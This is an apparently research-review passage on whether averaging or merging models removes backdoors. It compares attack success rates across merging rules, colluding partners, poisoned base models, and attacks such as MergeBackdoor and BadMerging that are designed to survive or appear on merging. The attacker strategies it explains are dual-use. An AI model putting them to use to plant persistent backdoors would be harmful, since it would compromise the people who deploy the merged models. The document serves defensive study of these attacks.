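| benign | 1/2 | 39.3% |
| InsertSent | 1/2 | 56.3% |
| Syntactic | 1/2 | 63.9% |
| LWS | 1/2 | 74.0% |
| InsertSent and Syntactic | 1/3 | 5.9% |
| InsertSent and LWS | 1/3 | 9.5% |
| LWS and Syntactic | 1/3 | 10.8% |
| benign and four other backdoored models | 1/6 | 8.1% |

A benign model gives the attacker's label to 4.1% of these inputs, so averaging with two partners removes nearly all of the backdoor, while averaging with one leaves a lot of it. Two backdoored partners also did much better than one benign partner. Going from three models to six helped very little, although the six-model figure comes from a different study with different training runs.

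The four pairs have the same $c$ but differ by up to 35 points, so the share alone does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that every backdoor here had the target "negative". A backdoored partner may tend to predict "negative" for any strange-looking sentence, which would shrink the clean margin. Li and colleagues also tried an InsertSent partner with the target "positive", and the BadNet ASR was 47.2% rather than 56.3%. That fits the explanation, but it is a single comparison.

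Averaging with one benign model sometimes dilutes a backdoor enough. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues averaged a vision transformer that had a BadNet backdoor with one benign model. The ASR fell from about 96% to 19.4%, against 10.1% for a benign model. The ASR of WaNet, a backdoor that slightly warps the image, fell to the benign level in every pair. Arora and colleagues had similar success with instruction-following language models. One model had learned to produce a malicious string in response to a trigger phrase, and averaging it with one benign model reduced the ASR from 98.5% to 2.0%. In another case, where a trigger phrase made the model judge texts too favourably, the ASR fell from 92% to 18%, close to the benign model's 15%.

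The malicious string may be especially easy to disrupt because the model has to choose the right word many times in a row and one failure spoils the output, whereas a classifier has to go wrong only once. But averaging also worked in the second case, which has no such long output, so the difference from SST-2 remains partly unexplained.

At the other extreme, Pawlak and colleagues averaged one image model containing an ordinary BadNets trigger with nine clean models for the same task. The averaged model's ASR was between 0.2% and 0.3% on both datasets, and its clean accuracy was the same as without the backdoored model. With ten models for one task, this kind of backdoor is no longer a threat.

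### The partners' training data

A defender rarely finds several models trained on the same dataset as the suspect model. The table gives the ASR after Arora and colleagues averaged their backdoored SST-2 models with the clean IMDB, Yelp and Amazon models. The first row adds a clean SST-2 model for comparison.

| Clean partners | BadNet | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
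| SST-2 | 59.3% | 34.7% | 38.5% | 66.1% | 58.0% |
| IMDB | 99.5% | 99.4% | 83.9% | 89.9% | 64.3% |
| Yelp | 84.8% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 82.3% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | 78.0% | 23.9% | 55.6% | 68.8% | 52.2% |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8% | 30.5% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 50.5% |
| IMDB and Amazon | 45.8% | 10.5% | 37.6% | 49.0% | 45.6% |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3% | 6.2% | 35.6% | 44.7% | 45.9% |
| IMDB, Yelp and Amazon | 13.1% | 5.1% | 30.1% | 36.9% | 42.9% |

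The IMDB partner was clean and had half the weight in the average, yet it lowered the BadNet backdoor's ASR by only half a percentage point. Averaging with all three partners lowered the ASR to 13.1%, about the same as the 12.7% that Arora and colleagues got from six SST-2 models. Partners from other sources can therefore dilute the backdoor, but a defender who has only one of them may see almost no reduction. The defender couldn't detect this failure from clean accuracy, which was almost the same with each partner.

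For all five triggers, IMDB was the worst single partner and Amazon the best. The standard training sets increase in size in the same order, from 25,000 reviews for IMDB to 560,000 for Yelp and 3.6 million for Amazon. If Arora and colleagues trained on the full sets, the Amazon model took far more training steps and probably moved further from the base, which would give it more influence on the average. Alternatively, a model trained on long IMDB reviews may be less confident on SST-2's short sentences, which would leave the backdoor a smaller clean margin to overcome. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

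Arora and colleagues also tried averaging with models they had not trained. They averaged the backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs of eight BERT sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, without detailed information about how these had been trained. The ASR fell well below that of the backdoored model alone, and for BITE it came close to the benign level. This is probably the most realistic test of ordinary averaging so far, and it again used two partners rather than one.

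### Training length

Arora and colleagues trained benign and backdoored models for three, six or nine epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged them in pairs. The repair worked less well when the backdoored model had trained for longer than the benign one. The worst result was an ASR of 67.3%, from averaging a backdoored model trained for nine epochs with a benign model trained for three.

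Work on merging for other purposes suggests why. According to *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025), lightly fine-tuned models stay closer to the base, so their task vectors are shorter. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports that a plain average is biased towards the models with longer task vectors. *DisTaC* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning image models for eight tasks at two learning rates, the higher of which produced much longer vectors. One long vector among short ones worsened every merging method, by up to 14%, because the merged model mostly followed the long one's direction.

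If the suspect's task vector is twice as long as its partner's, the suspect has a nominal share of one half but supplies two thirds of the total length. Using two thirds in the toy formula raises the margin from +1 to +2.7. This is only a rough guide, because the extra length may not lie in the backdoor's direction.

*Task Alignment* includes a simple remedy: shrink every task vector to the length of the shortest before averaging. A defender who has the base model could do this in seconds. None of the three works measured attack success rate, so it is unknown whether this would help against backdoors, but it would be easy to test.

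To address the 67.3% result, Arora and colleagues returned to the pool of one benign and five backdoored models, let each have any of the three training lengths, and tested 200 of the 729 possible combinations. The ASR varied somewhat but stayed near the benign model's, and they conclude that the defence does not depend on training length.

This evidence is convincing for large, mixed pools. It does not help a defender with one partner, and it is weak evidence about the worst case for a large pool. For any given backdoor, only one of the 729 combinations has the backdoored model trained for nine epochs and all the others for three, so a random sample of 200 had about a 27% chance of including it. Random mixing is a fair model of partners from unrelated publishers, but an attacker can choose to train for longer than most people do.

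### The merging rule

The experiments so far used the plain mean, but people who merge models often use more elaborate rules. A popular one is *TIES-Merging* (2023), which was designed to stop models for different tasks from interfering with one another. It has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest entries and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, choose the sign, plus or minus, that has the larger total across the models.
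3. Average only the entries that have the chosen sign, leaving out the zeros.

The third step can undo the dilution. Suppose the backdoor raised a weight by 0.6 in the suspect, while the clean partner's fine-tuning raised it by 0.02. The plain average raises the weight by 0.31. TIES trims the 0.02 to zero and leaves it out of the mean, so the weight rises by 0.6.

In the six-model SST-2 pool of Arora and colleagues, TIES did as well as plain averaging, with a mean ASR over the five attacks of 22.8%, compared with 23.1% for the plain average. Fisher merging, which gives more weight to the parameters that matter most to each model, left 23.5%. On three other text datasets, TIES was within a few points of the plain average. But when Li and colleagues merged a BadNet model with an InsertSent model, TIES left the BadNet ASR at 88.7%, compared with 56.3% for the plain average. When the BadNet model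 was merged with a benign model instead, the figures were 69.2% and 39.3%. They tested 30 pairs of text models on three datasets, and TIES left a higher average ASR than the plain average in every one.

The obvious explanation is pool size. If each model keeps a random 20% of its changes, a single partner has an 80% chance of having a zero where the suspect has a backdoor change, but the chance that all five partners have a zero there is only 33%. In a larger pool, some partner will usually have an entry that dilutes the change or has the opposite sign.

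The same arithmetic shows that this can't be the full explanation. If we assume for simplicity that all surviving entries have the same sign, a change that survives the suspect's own trimming keeps on average 90% of its strength in a pair and 61% in a pool of six, while plain averaging leaves 50% and 17%. TIES should therefore have done clearly worse than plain averaging in the pool of six as well. Perhaps it didn't because models trained for the same task change many of the same weights, so the partners' entries overlap with the suspect's far more often than they would by chance.

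Dilution may also depend on the scale factor, which multiplies the merged task vector at the end. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) notes that with a factor of 1, TIES produces a much larger change than a plain average, and one close to a sum where the models' changes do not overlap. In its own merges of four specialist models, a factor of 0.5 preserved 36% of the specialists' gains and a factor of 1.5 preserved 76%. A larger factor would presumably preserve more of a backdoor too, so two studies that both use TIES can dilute a backdoor by considerably different amounts.

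Results on images are also evidence against pool size being the only cause. In ten pairs of vision transformers on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that TIES was mostly within a few points of plain averaging, and it was better when a BadNet model was merged with a benign partner, at 10.2% against 19.4%. But plain averaging had already almost removed many of these backdoors, so little was left for TIES to preserve. The partners' data also seems to matter, since Arora and colleagues found that TIES was worse than plain averaging when the partners were trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. Settling the question would require running TIES on two to six of the same models with a fixed scale factor.

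Other merging rules can be more erratic than plain averaging. DARE randomly deletes part of each task vector and enlarges the rest. Li and colleagues used it to merge two models for AG News, a news classification dataset, one with an InsertSent backdoor and the other with an LWS backdoor. In the merged model, the attack success rate was 99.6% for InsertSent and 1.2% for LWS. With plain averaging, the rates were 39.5% and 17.8%. On present evidence, plain averaging is the safer choice for a defender who has one or two other models to merge with.

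### Trigger type

After averaging with one benign model, some triggers survive much better than others, but their ranking changes with the dataset. The table gives the ASR after averaging, with the benign model's own ASR in brackets. The first column is from Arora and colleagues, and the others are from Li and colleagues. The task in the MNLI dataset is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

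| Trigger | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa-large | MNLI, RoBERTa-large | AG News, RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (rare words) | 59.3% (8.6%) | 39.3% (4.1%) | 47.8% (12.3%) | 65.4% (1.9%) |
| InsertSent (fixed sentence) | 34.7% (3.8%) | 5.5% (2.2%) | 23.2% (12.6%) | 56.6% (0.5%) |
| Syntactic (sentence structure) | 38.5% (16.8%) | 24.9% (16.5%) | 47.0% (36.9%) | 36.4% (1.1%) |
| LWS (synonyms) | 66.1% (21.5%) | 43.3% (12.8%) | 65.6% (26.4%) | 14.0% (0.5%) |

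The rare words are durable everywhere. LWS is the most durable trigger on SST-2 and MNLI by raw ASR but the weakest on AG News. InsertSent almost disappears on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large but keeps more than half of its success on AG News. Its fixed sentence was an ordinary remark about watching a film on SST-2 and an unrelated proverb on the other two datasets. The proverb is probably easier for a model to recognise on AG News because it never occurs in normal news, but that wouldn't explain InsertSent's low figure on MNLI, where the proverb was just as out of place.

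The attacker's target label can matter as much as the trigger. When an InsertSent model was averaged with a BadNet model on SST-2, the InsertSent ASR was 7.4% if its target was "negative" and 71.2% if it was "positive". The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target, so they cannot use these results to determine how many models to average with a particular suspect.

### Poisoning rate

In the six-model pool of Arora and colleagues, backdoors learned from fewer poisoned examples were only slightly easier to dilute. For LWS on SST-2, the ASR after averaging rose from 26.8% with 1% of the training data poisoned to 32.0% with 20%. For BadNet it stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at every rate. On QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, four of the five attacks were clearly more durable at 20% than at 10%, though. The ASR for LWS, for instance, rose from 16.9% to 31.5%.

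The pairs that Li and colleagues tested have no steady trend:

| Pair on SST-2 | Backdoor measured | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet and InsertSent | BadNet | 58.3% | 66.6% | 56.3% |
| BadNet and InsertSent | InsertSent | 27.2% | 8.9% | 7.4% |
| BadNet and LWS | BadNet | 62.7% | 83.7% | 74.0% |
| BadNet and LWS | LWS | 28.9% | 46.3% | 50.3% |
| BadNet and Syntactic | BadNet | 64.9% | 67.9% | 63.9% |
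| BadNet and Syntactic | Syntactic | 30.5% | 26.9% | 29.0% |

The ASR figures come from 444 triggered sentences, so differences of a few points mean little. The InsertSent difference is too large to dismiss this way, but it is the opposite of what one would expect, since the backdoor from 1% poisoned data was more durable than the one from 20%. A likely reason for the lack of a trend is that 1% of SST-2 is still more than 600 sentences, enough for a model to learn a simple trigger almost perfectly. At that rate, the BadNet models of Arora and colleagues had an ASR of 99.7% before any averaging. An attacker who poisons little data to avoid detection therefore loses hardly any durability, at least with rare words as the trigger.

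## Do the partners share the backdoor? Common attackers and poisoned base models

Averaging dilutes a backdoor only to the extent that the other models lack it. Arora and colleagues allow the other models to be compromised, but only if they are "backdoored by other patterns", and the five attacks in their SST-2 pool met this condition by design. Pawlak and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker supplies exactly one of the models. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) proposes a defence for people who merge models to combine skills. It also assumes that the attacker supplies only some of the models, and that the attacker knows nothing about the merging procedure.

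Partners from a public repository may share a backdoor. One attacker can upload several models under different names, and honest publishers can fine-tune the same poisoned base without knowing it is poisoned. An attacker can also publish models that have no working backdoor until somebody merges them.

### The backdoor's share when several models carry it

Take the idealised case again, in which every model has learned the same skill $s$. If $k$ of the $n$ models also contain the same backdoor vector $b$, their mean is

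$$\theta_0 + s + \frac{k}{n}\,b.$$

In the toy calculation for film reviews, the backdoor flipped a typical review when its share was above 0.4. Two copies among six models give a share of one third, which is too small, but three copies give one half, which is enough. To stay below the threshold, the defender needs more than 1.5 unaffected partners for every copy of the backdoor in the pool. The 0.4 is invented, but a real backdoor also has some threshold, and the defender knows neither the threshold nor $k$.

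A poisoned base is worse. Suppose the base is $\theta_0 + b$, and fine-tuning model $i$ removes a fraction $r_i$ of the backdoor. The mean of the fine-tuned models is then

$$\theta_0 + s + (1-\bar r)\,b,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the $r_i$. If fine-tuning leaves the backdoor intact, its share is 1 whether the defender averages two models or two hundred. Additional partners only bring the result closer to a typical descendant of the base.

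Smaller merging coefficients don't help either. They scale the task vectors, and a task vector measured from the poisoned base does not contain $b$. The only trace of the backdoor in it is whatever part fine-tuning removed, with a minus sign. Shrinking all the task vectors to the length of the shortest might help against a suspect model that was trained for unusually long, but here it would restore some of the backdoor that fine-tuning had removed.

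### Two pairs of colluding models

Li and colleagues tested collusion with four RoBERTa-large models for SST-2, two with one backdoor and two with another. They compared plain averaging with their own defence, module switching.

| Two models of each kind | First backdoor's ASR: averaging / switching | Second backdoor's ASR: averaging / switching | Mean ASR: averaging / switching |
|---|---|---|---|
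| BadNet and InsertSent | 56.3% / 32.0% | 7.4% / 9.1% | 31.9% / 20.5% |
| BadNet and LWS | 74.0% / 51.1% | 50.3% / 60.3% | 62.2% / 55.7% |
| BadNet and Syntactic | 63.9% / 42.4% | 29.0% / 24.2% | 46.4% / 33.3% |

The averaging figures are the same, to the last decimal, as those for one model of each kind. This is what one would expect if the colluding models were exact copies, since

$$\frac{A + A + B + B}{4} = \frac{A + B}{2}.$$

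The averaging half of the test confirms arithmetically that a duplicate does not count as a partner. A defender who mistakes two pairs of copies for four independent models can still expect far more protection than they get, because adding a third model with a different backdoor had been enough to remove nearly all of the BadNet backdoor.

Exact copies are easy to catch by comparing the files. An attacker could fine-tune one copy a little further so that the files differ, but the weights would still be suspiciously close. Pawlak and colleagues measured cosine similarities of about 0.55 between task vectors from separate runs on the same dataset, so a pair with a similarity near 1 would stand out. A more careful attacker would train each model separately on the same poisoned data.

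### The same trigger in separately trained models

Separate training runs produce different backdoor vectors even if the trigger and target are the same. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ models have backdoor vectors of equal length and that any two of these have cosine similarity $\rho$. Along the direction of any one of them, the mean keeps a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{n}.$$

This gives $k/n$ for copies ($\rho = 1$) and $1/n$ for unrelated backdoors ($\rho = 0$). Pawlak and colleagues report similarities between 0.39 and 0.47 for BadNets vectors in image models, but these are not suitable values for $\rho$. A backdoor vector is the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one, and one of their procedures subtracts each of several clean models from the same backdoored model. Two differences that share a model have a cosine of about 0.5 even without a backdoor, if the task vectors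 are equally long and equally similar to one another.

Averaging such models is a more informative test. Li and colleagues describe one of their tests as using identical backdoors, but the two models had opposite target labels. Both had learned the BadNet trigger on SST-2, one with the target "negative" and the other with the target "positive". Their average had an ASR of 78.0% for the "negative" target and 2.4% for the "positive" one, so the backdoors did not cancel, as equal and opposite ones would have. Averaging with a benign model had left the "negative" backdoor at 39.3%, so the partner with the opposite target was much less useful than a benign one. Perhaps both models had learned to react strongly to the rare trigger words, and the average kept that reaction but favored one target. The test does not cover two models with the same target label.

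The closest published test concerns shortcuts rather than backdoors. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned BERT models on SST-2 after inserting special tokens into some sentences, so that a simple rule about the tokens determined the label. In the "token in context" rule, for example, one of two tokens decides the label, but only if a third token is also present. This is much like a backdoor, except that the rule can produce either label.

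Zaman and colleagues measured accuracy along the straight line between two models that had both learned the token-in-context rule and had each learned a second rule that the other had not. Accuracy on the shared rule dropped slightly, while the other two rules were mostly lost. When they averaged six models that had each learned a different rule, the averaged model lost almost all of the rules and was more accurate on the original task than the individual models. These results support both sides of the dilution argument, that averaging removes what only one model has learned and keeps what the models share, whether or not the defender wants to keep it.

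Another experiment by Zaman and colleagues shows that two models having the same behaviour isn't always enough to preserve it when they are merged. One model had learned the token-in-context rule, and the other had learned a simpler rule in which the token decides the label regardless of the context token. Both models were perfect on the token-in-context test, because the two rules agree on those sentences, but accuracy still dropped partway between the models. Zaman and colleagues conclude that one underlying skill was replacing the other. They also found that different models tend to use similar weights for shared knowledge and distinct weights for unshared knowledge. Two backdoored models with an ASR of 100% for the same trigger could therefore still lose the backdoor when averaged, if they recognise the trigger in different ways. An attacker who fine-tunes the same base twice on the same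 poisoned data would probably avoid this problem.

Backdoors that are similar but not identical may also reinforce each other. Pawlak and colleagues added pairs of backdoor vectors to an image model and found that the second often raised the ASR of the first. The effect was strong when the trigger patches had different random seeds or positions, and weaker when the target classes or tasks differed. Two independent attackers could therefore strengthen each other's backdoors by choosing similar patches and the same target. The text backdoors in Arora and colleagues' pool all had the target "negative" and still diluted one another well, so a shared target alone is not enough for backdoors to reinforce each other.

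### Module switching

Li and colleagues designed module switching for defenders with few partners, and present it as more resistant to collusion than averaging. Each transformer layer has six main weight matrices, or modules, with four in the attention block and two in the feed-forward block. The defender copies each of RoBERTa-large's 144 modules whole from one of the available models instead of averaging across models. The idea is that a backdoor depends on several modified modules working together, and that different backdoored models rarely use the same ones, so mixing modules should separate the ones a backdoor needs.

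A search program chooses which model supplies each module. It penalises patterns in which neighbouring or directly connected modules come from the same model, and patterns that use one model too much. The search uses neither data nor the models' weights, so one pattern can serve for every model with the same architecture. For two RoBERTa-large models, the search took 2.6 hours and each merge then took 16 seconds. A different random seed gives a different pattern, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for the pattern used.

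Each pattern for two models has a mirror image, in which every module comes from the other model. To choose between a pattern and its mirror image, the defender uses a small set of clean examples. The defender creates artificial inputs that push the models towards each class in turn, and treats a class as suspicious if its artificial input produces internal features very unlike those of clean examples from other classes. The defender then keeps the candidate whose features on clean examples are farthest from the suspicious features.

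With only two models, module switching can work much better than averaging. For a BadNet model and a benign one on SST-2, it left an ASR of 12.2%, compared with 39.3% for averaging. With three differently backdoored models, it improved little on averaging. The mean ASR was 8.7% to 18.1%, compared with 9.2% to 20.7% for averaging, and switching was slightly worse in one of the four combinations.

#### What the two-layer theorem proves

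Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem about networks of two linear layers, $W_2W_1x$. Models $i$ and $j$ start from the same base and add their own changes to both layers. Leaving out the small product of the two changes, define

$$p = W_2\big(\Delta W_1^j - \Delta W_1^i\big)x, \qquad q = \big(\Delta W_2^j - \Delta W_2^i\big)W_1x.$$

Here $p$ is the change in model $i$'s output if one replaces its first layer with $j$'s, and $q$ is the change if one replaces its second layer. The averaged model's output is $(p+q)/2$ away from $i$'s and equally far from $j$'s, so its total distance from the two is $\lVert p+q\rVert$. A switched model differs from one of them by $p$ and from the other by $q$, up to sign, so its total distance is $\lVert p\rVert + \lVert q\rVert$. The theorem then follows from the triangle inequality:

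$$\lVert p+q\rVert \le \lVert p\rVert + \lVert q\rVert.$$

A switched model is therefore at least as far from the two backdoored models as their average is, but this distance does not guarantee a low ASR. Suppose that model $i$'s backdoor adds 10 to the margin in the toy calculation, 9 through the first layer and 1 through the second, and that $j$ is clean. Averaging the two models keeps 5 of this increase. One switched model keeps 9, so its backdoor is nearly intact, and the other keeps 1, so it is nearly clean. The mean over the two switched models is 5, the same as for averaging.

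This holds beyond the example. Li and colleagues prove that the two switched models' departures from the base model have the same sum as the original models' departures, and take this as a sign that switching preserves ordinary skills. In their linear setting, the same identity applies to the backdoor, so switching leaves as much of it on average as averaging the models does. The total distance is also the same for both switched models, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing between them.

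In experiments on six pairs of backdoored SST-2 models, more than half of the improvement over plain averaging came from the selection step. The chosen candidates had a mean ASR of 32.4% and the rejected ones 41.9%. The mean of all the candidates was 37.2%, only three points better than the 40.2% for plain averaging. Switching itself may still help in a real network, where a backdoor can depend on modified layers reinforcing each other, but the theorem leaves out the product term that contains this interaction.

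Module switching also needs the models to differ. If $i$ and $j$ contain the same backdoor in the same weights, neither $p$ nor $q$ affects it, and every switched model has the full backdoor. The collusion test did not cover this case because each pool contained two different backdoors. The theorem assumes the base weights are clean, so it gives no guarantee against a poisoned base. Li and colleagues tested only classifiers, not models that generate text.

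### Poisoned base models

An attacker who poisons a base model needs the backdoor to survive other people's fine-tuning. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this with traffic signs. The attacker published a backdoored classifier of German signs, and a user fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, a "handcrafted" one disappeared after a single epoch, and one built into the network's architecture remained after many epochs.

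The backdoor's slow fading during fine-tuning matters most when models are averaged. If six users each stop training when half of the backdoor is gone, the average of their models also keeps half of it, and in the toy calculation the backdoor still works. Fine-tuning would have to remove more than 60% of it on average before the attack failed.

Averaging any number of partners would not remove the structural backdoor if they all had the same tampered architecture, because averaging changes only the weights. A defender would probably avoid the backdoor by loading the averaged weights into a trusted copy of the standard architecture, as long as the tampered component has no weights of its own that the model needs.

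Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, give a more general reason to doubt that fine-tuning removes a backdoor from a base model. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures with a small box whose position gave away the class, and the networks learned to rely on the box rather than the object. Their analysis shows that two models must rely on different features if there is a loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. Fine-tuned models usually have no such barrier between them and their base, so fine-tuning may not have changed which features the model relies on. This evidence is only suggestive, because two models without a barrier can still rely on different features. But a trigger could be even more persistent than the box. Fine-tuning on pictures without boxes forces a network to use other features, whereas fine-tuning on clean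 data puts no direct pressure on a backdoored network to change its response to a trigger that is absent from the data.

Defenders can't avoid a common base model, because averaging depends on it. The BERT results of Arora and colleagues, including those with the eight models from Hugging Face, therefore assume that Google's original model was clean. That assumption is reasonable for BERT but not for every base model on a public repository.

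*From Parameters to Feature Space* points out that people frequently download models, fine-tune them and upload them again, so models can share a distant ancestor without sharing a more recent one. Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor to Google's BERT and publishes the result as an improved base for sentiment analysis. Models fine-tuned from the attacker's version would share the backdoor, while those fine-tuned directly from Google's would not. If the attacker has not moved the weights too far, all of these models could still be averaged because they all descend from Google's model, and the backdoor's share would be at most $k/n$. So a defender should prefer partners that descend from the original release by different routes, if their publishers document this reliably. If the original release is itself poisoned, only a model with a separate origin can help, and combining it with the suspect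 requires the alignment methods that work unevenly on large transformers.

No published experiment seems to have averaged several descendants of a poisoned base and measured the ASR. A straightforward test would be to poison a base, fine-tune six copies on clean data, and average two to six of them. The simple formula predicts an ASR close to that of a typical descendant, regardless of how many are averaged. The actual ASR could be higher. If the task vectors are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.55, the mean of six is only about 79% as long as each one, so the averaged model is closer to the poisoned base than any of the descendants are. If each fine-tuning run weakened the backdoor through random changes of its own, averaging would cancel some of those changes and could restore the backdoor.

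Even a clean base can give all its descendants the same weakness. Pawlak and colleagues distinguish ordinary trigger patches from "inherent triggers", which an attacker finds by searching for a patch that already fools the published base model. They tested patches covering 1% of the image on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. The inherent triggers worked on the base and still worked after several clean fine-tuned models were merged, with no backdoored model in the pool. Ordinary triggers had no effect in such a pool. An inherent trigger behaves like a backdoor with a share of 1, although it isn't strictly a backdoor because nobody planted it. Adding more clean partners from the same base will not dilute it.

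### Models that are harmless until merged

All of these calculations assume that the merged model's backdoor is some fraction of what its ingredients contain. More generally, Zaman and colleagues propose that a merged model's score on any test of knowledge will broadly lie between the lowest and highest scores of its ingredients. If this always held for triggered inputs, a defender could make a safe merged model by averaging only models with a low ASR.

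Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, show that it does not hold against a deliberate attack. Their method, MergeBackdoor, trains several models together so that the trigger has no effect on any model used alone but activates the backdoor once the models are merged. They tested vision transformers, BERT and two language models with 7 billion parameters, Llama2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B, on a total of 12 datasets. The models' ASRs were all at the level of random guessing before merging, and the merged models' ASR reached nearly 100%. Existing detection methods also found nothing wrong with the separate models.

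Besides plain averaging, Wang and colleagues tested the attack with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and varied settings such as the weight given to each model. They found that the backdoor could keep a high ASR wherever the merged model still performed normally on clean inputs. A defender therefore can't count on a different merging rule to remove the backdoor while leaving the skill intact.

Two clean models can have a backdoored average. Suppose that the response to a trigger depends on the product $uv$ of two quantities inside the network, and that averaging the weights also averages $u$ and $v$. Model A has $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, while model B has $u = 0$ and $v = 1$. The product is zero in both, so neither responds to the trigger. In their average, $u$ and $v$ are both one half, so the product is one quarter. If that is enough to change the label, the average has a backdoor that neither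 A nor B has. Real networks multiply and transform their internal values many times, so there are many places where training can create such combinations.

In this example, module switching could be worse than averaging. If $u$ and $v$ depend on different modules, one switched model has $u = v = 1$ and the backdoor at full strength, while the other has $u = v = 0$ and is clean. The outcome would depend entirely on which model the selection step picks. Nobody seems to have tested module switching against MergeBackdoor.

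A practical weakness of the attack is that the victim must merge the right models. If a defender picks five partners at random from 20 candidates, two of which form the attacker's pair, the chance of picking both is about 5%. The attacker can improve the odds by publishing more models or by advertising a set that works well together. The tests with BERT and vision transformers also used models specialized for different tasks, such as IMDb reviews and AG News, which fits people who want to combine skills but differs from averaging models for one task. Additional clean partners should weaken the effect. In the toy example, adding four models with $u = v = 0$ to the pair reduces the product to 1/36. But Wang and colleagues report that MergeBackdoor remains effective when more than two models are merged, so the trained version may be more robust than the toy example.

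The risk extends beyond triggers. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that an attacker can prepare language models that are safe individually but lose their safety training when merged.

### Why a trained curve could repair two models with the same poison

Path repair worked for Zhao and colleagues even though both endpoints were trained on the same poisoned images, so $k = n = 2$. They got a similar result when 30% of one endpoint's training data and 10% of the other's was poisoned.

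This is possible because the curve doesn't have to follow the straight line between the models. If the trained weights $\theta$ were exactly halfway between $w_1$ and $w_2$, the Bezier formula would reduce to the straight line, $(1-t)w_1 + tw_2$. In general, it can be written as

$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)w_1 + tw_2 + 2t(1-t)\left(\theta - \frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\right).$$

Clean-data training controls the last term. Plain averaging has no such term, so its result can only contain what is already in the two models.

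The numbers don't fit the idea that $\theta$ is free of the backdoor and simply dilutes it. If both endpoints contained the same backdoor vector at full strength and $\theta$ contained none, the backdoor's share along the curve would be $1 - 2t(1-t)$. At $t = 0.1$, where the repaired VGG network had an ASR of 1.1%, the share would still be 82%. To bring it down to the toy threshold of 0.4, $\theta$ would need to contain the backdoor at more than twice its original strength with the opposite sign. There is no obvious reason why training on clean images would produce that.

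A better explanation is that the two networks behaved the same way but had different backdoor vectors. They came from different random starts, so their hidden units were in different orders and the trigger probably ran through different weights. Clean training could move $\theta$ to a point where networks along the whole curve did the ordinary task well, without any pressure to keep the trigger working. Lubana and colleagues found something comparable in their box experiments. They easily found low-loss quadratic curves between a network that relied on the box and one that did not, but models along these curves did not all rely on the same features. They also stress that such a curve depends on the data used to train it.

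Clean training explains only part of the result. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, fine-tuning a backdoored network left an ASR of 19%, while the curve left 1.3% at $t = 0.2$. Clean accuracy was also lower on the curve, at 80% compared with 83% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably removes less of the backdoor because it can lower the clean loss without moving far from the original weights, while a curve between two separate networks has to move far from them.

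Zhao and colleagues' own evidence comes from input gradients, which measure how a model's loss changes as its input changes. The gradients of models on the curve were closer to those of the endpoints for clean images than for triggered ones. This fits with the curve's models treating clean images as before and triggered images differently, but it describes the repair more than it explains it. The argument also assumes that the loss stays constant along the curve, which training ensures only for clean images.

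If the repair worked because the models had separate starting points, two models built from the same poisoned base are a much harder case. They would share both the backdoor behaviour and the weights that carry it. This makes them similar to a suspect model and its own fine-tuned copy, and path repair failed with that pair against a blended trigger. Zhao and colleagues recommend the one-model version when two tampered models are very close in weight space, so a defender with two descendants of a poisoned base may have no better option than the version that failed in that test.

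## Can a backdoor be trained to survive averaging?

Averaging weakened the SST-2 backdoors because each attacker had trained the backdoor to work in a complete model, and averaging scales down each model's contribution. An attacker who expects merging can account for this during training. BadMerging, the attack that Zhang and colleagues designed in 2024, does so even though the attacker supplies only one model and does not know which other models will be merged, which merging rule the victim will use or which coefficient the model will receive.

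In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The victim then merged the result with five clean models that classified makes of car, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and breeds of pet. Four older attacks had ASRs of 89% to 100% on the attacker's own model. After the victim merged the models by task arithmetic, adding every task vector with a coefficient of 0.3, the ASRs of these attacks fell to between 0.7% and 21%, while BadMerging's ASR was 98%.

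### Why the merging coefficient stops mattering

CLIP turns an image into a feature vector $z$ and the name of each class $c$ into a vector $t_c$, then predicts the class whose $t_c$ has the largest dot product with $z$. Zhang and colleagues tracked the features of triggered images while changing the coefficient of the attacker's model. With an ordinary backdoor and a coefficient of 1, the features formed a tight cluster inside the attacker's class. As the coefficient fell, they moved away from the cluster and scattered according to what the images showed, and at 0 the trigger had no effect.

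BadMerging changes where that movement ends. The attacker uses a trigger that already misleads the clean base model, so triggered images are in the attacker's class even at a coefficient of 0. The attacker's own model also obeys the trigger, which takes care of a coefficient of 1. Now suppose that the features move in a straight line from $z_0$ to $z_1$ as the coefficient $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. The lead of the attacker's class $a$ over any other class $c$ is then

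$$\langle (1-\lambda)z_0 + \lambda z_1,\; t_a - t_c\rangle = (1-\lambda)\langle z_0,\, t_a - t_c\rangle + \lambda\langle z_1,\, t_a - t_c\rangle.$$

If the attacker's class leads at both endpoints, both terms on the right are positive, and so is their sum. No coefficient between 0 and 1 removes the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the victim will pick.

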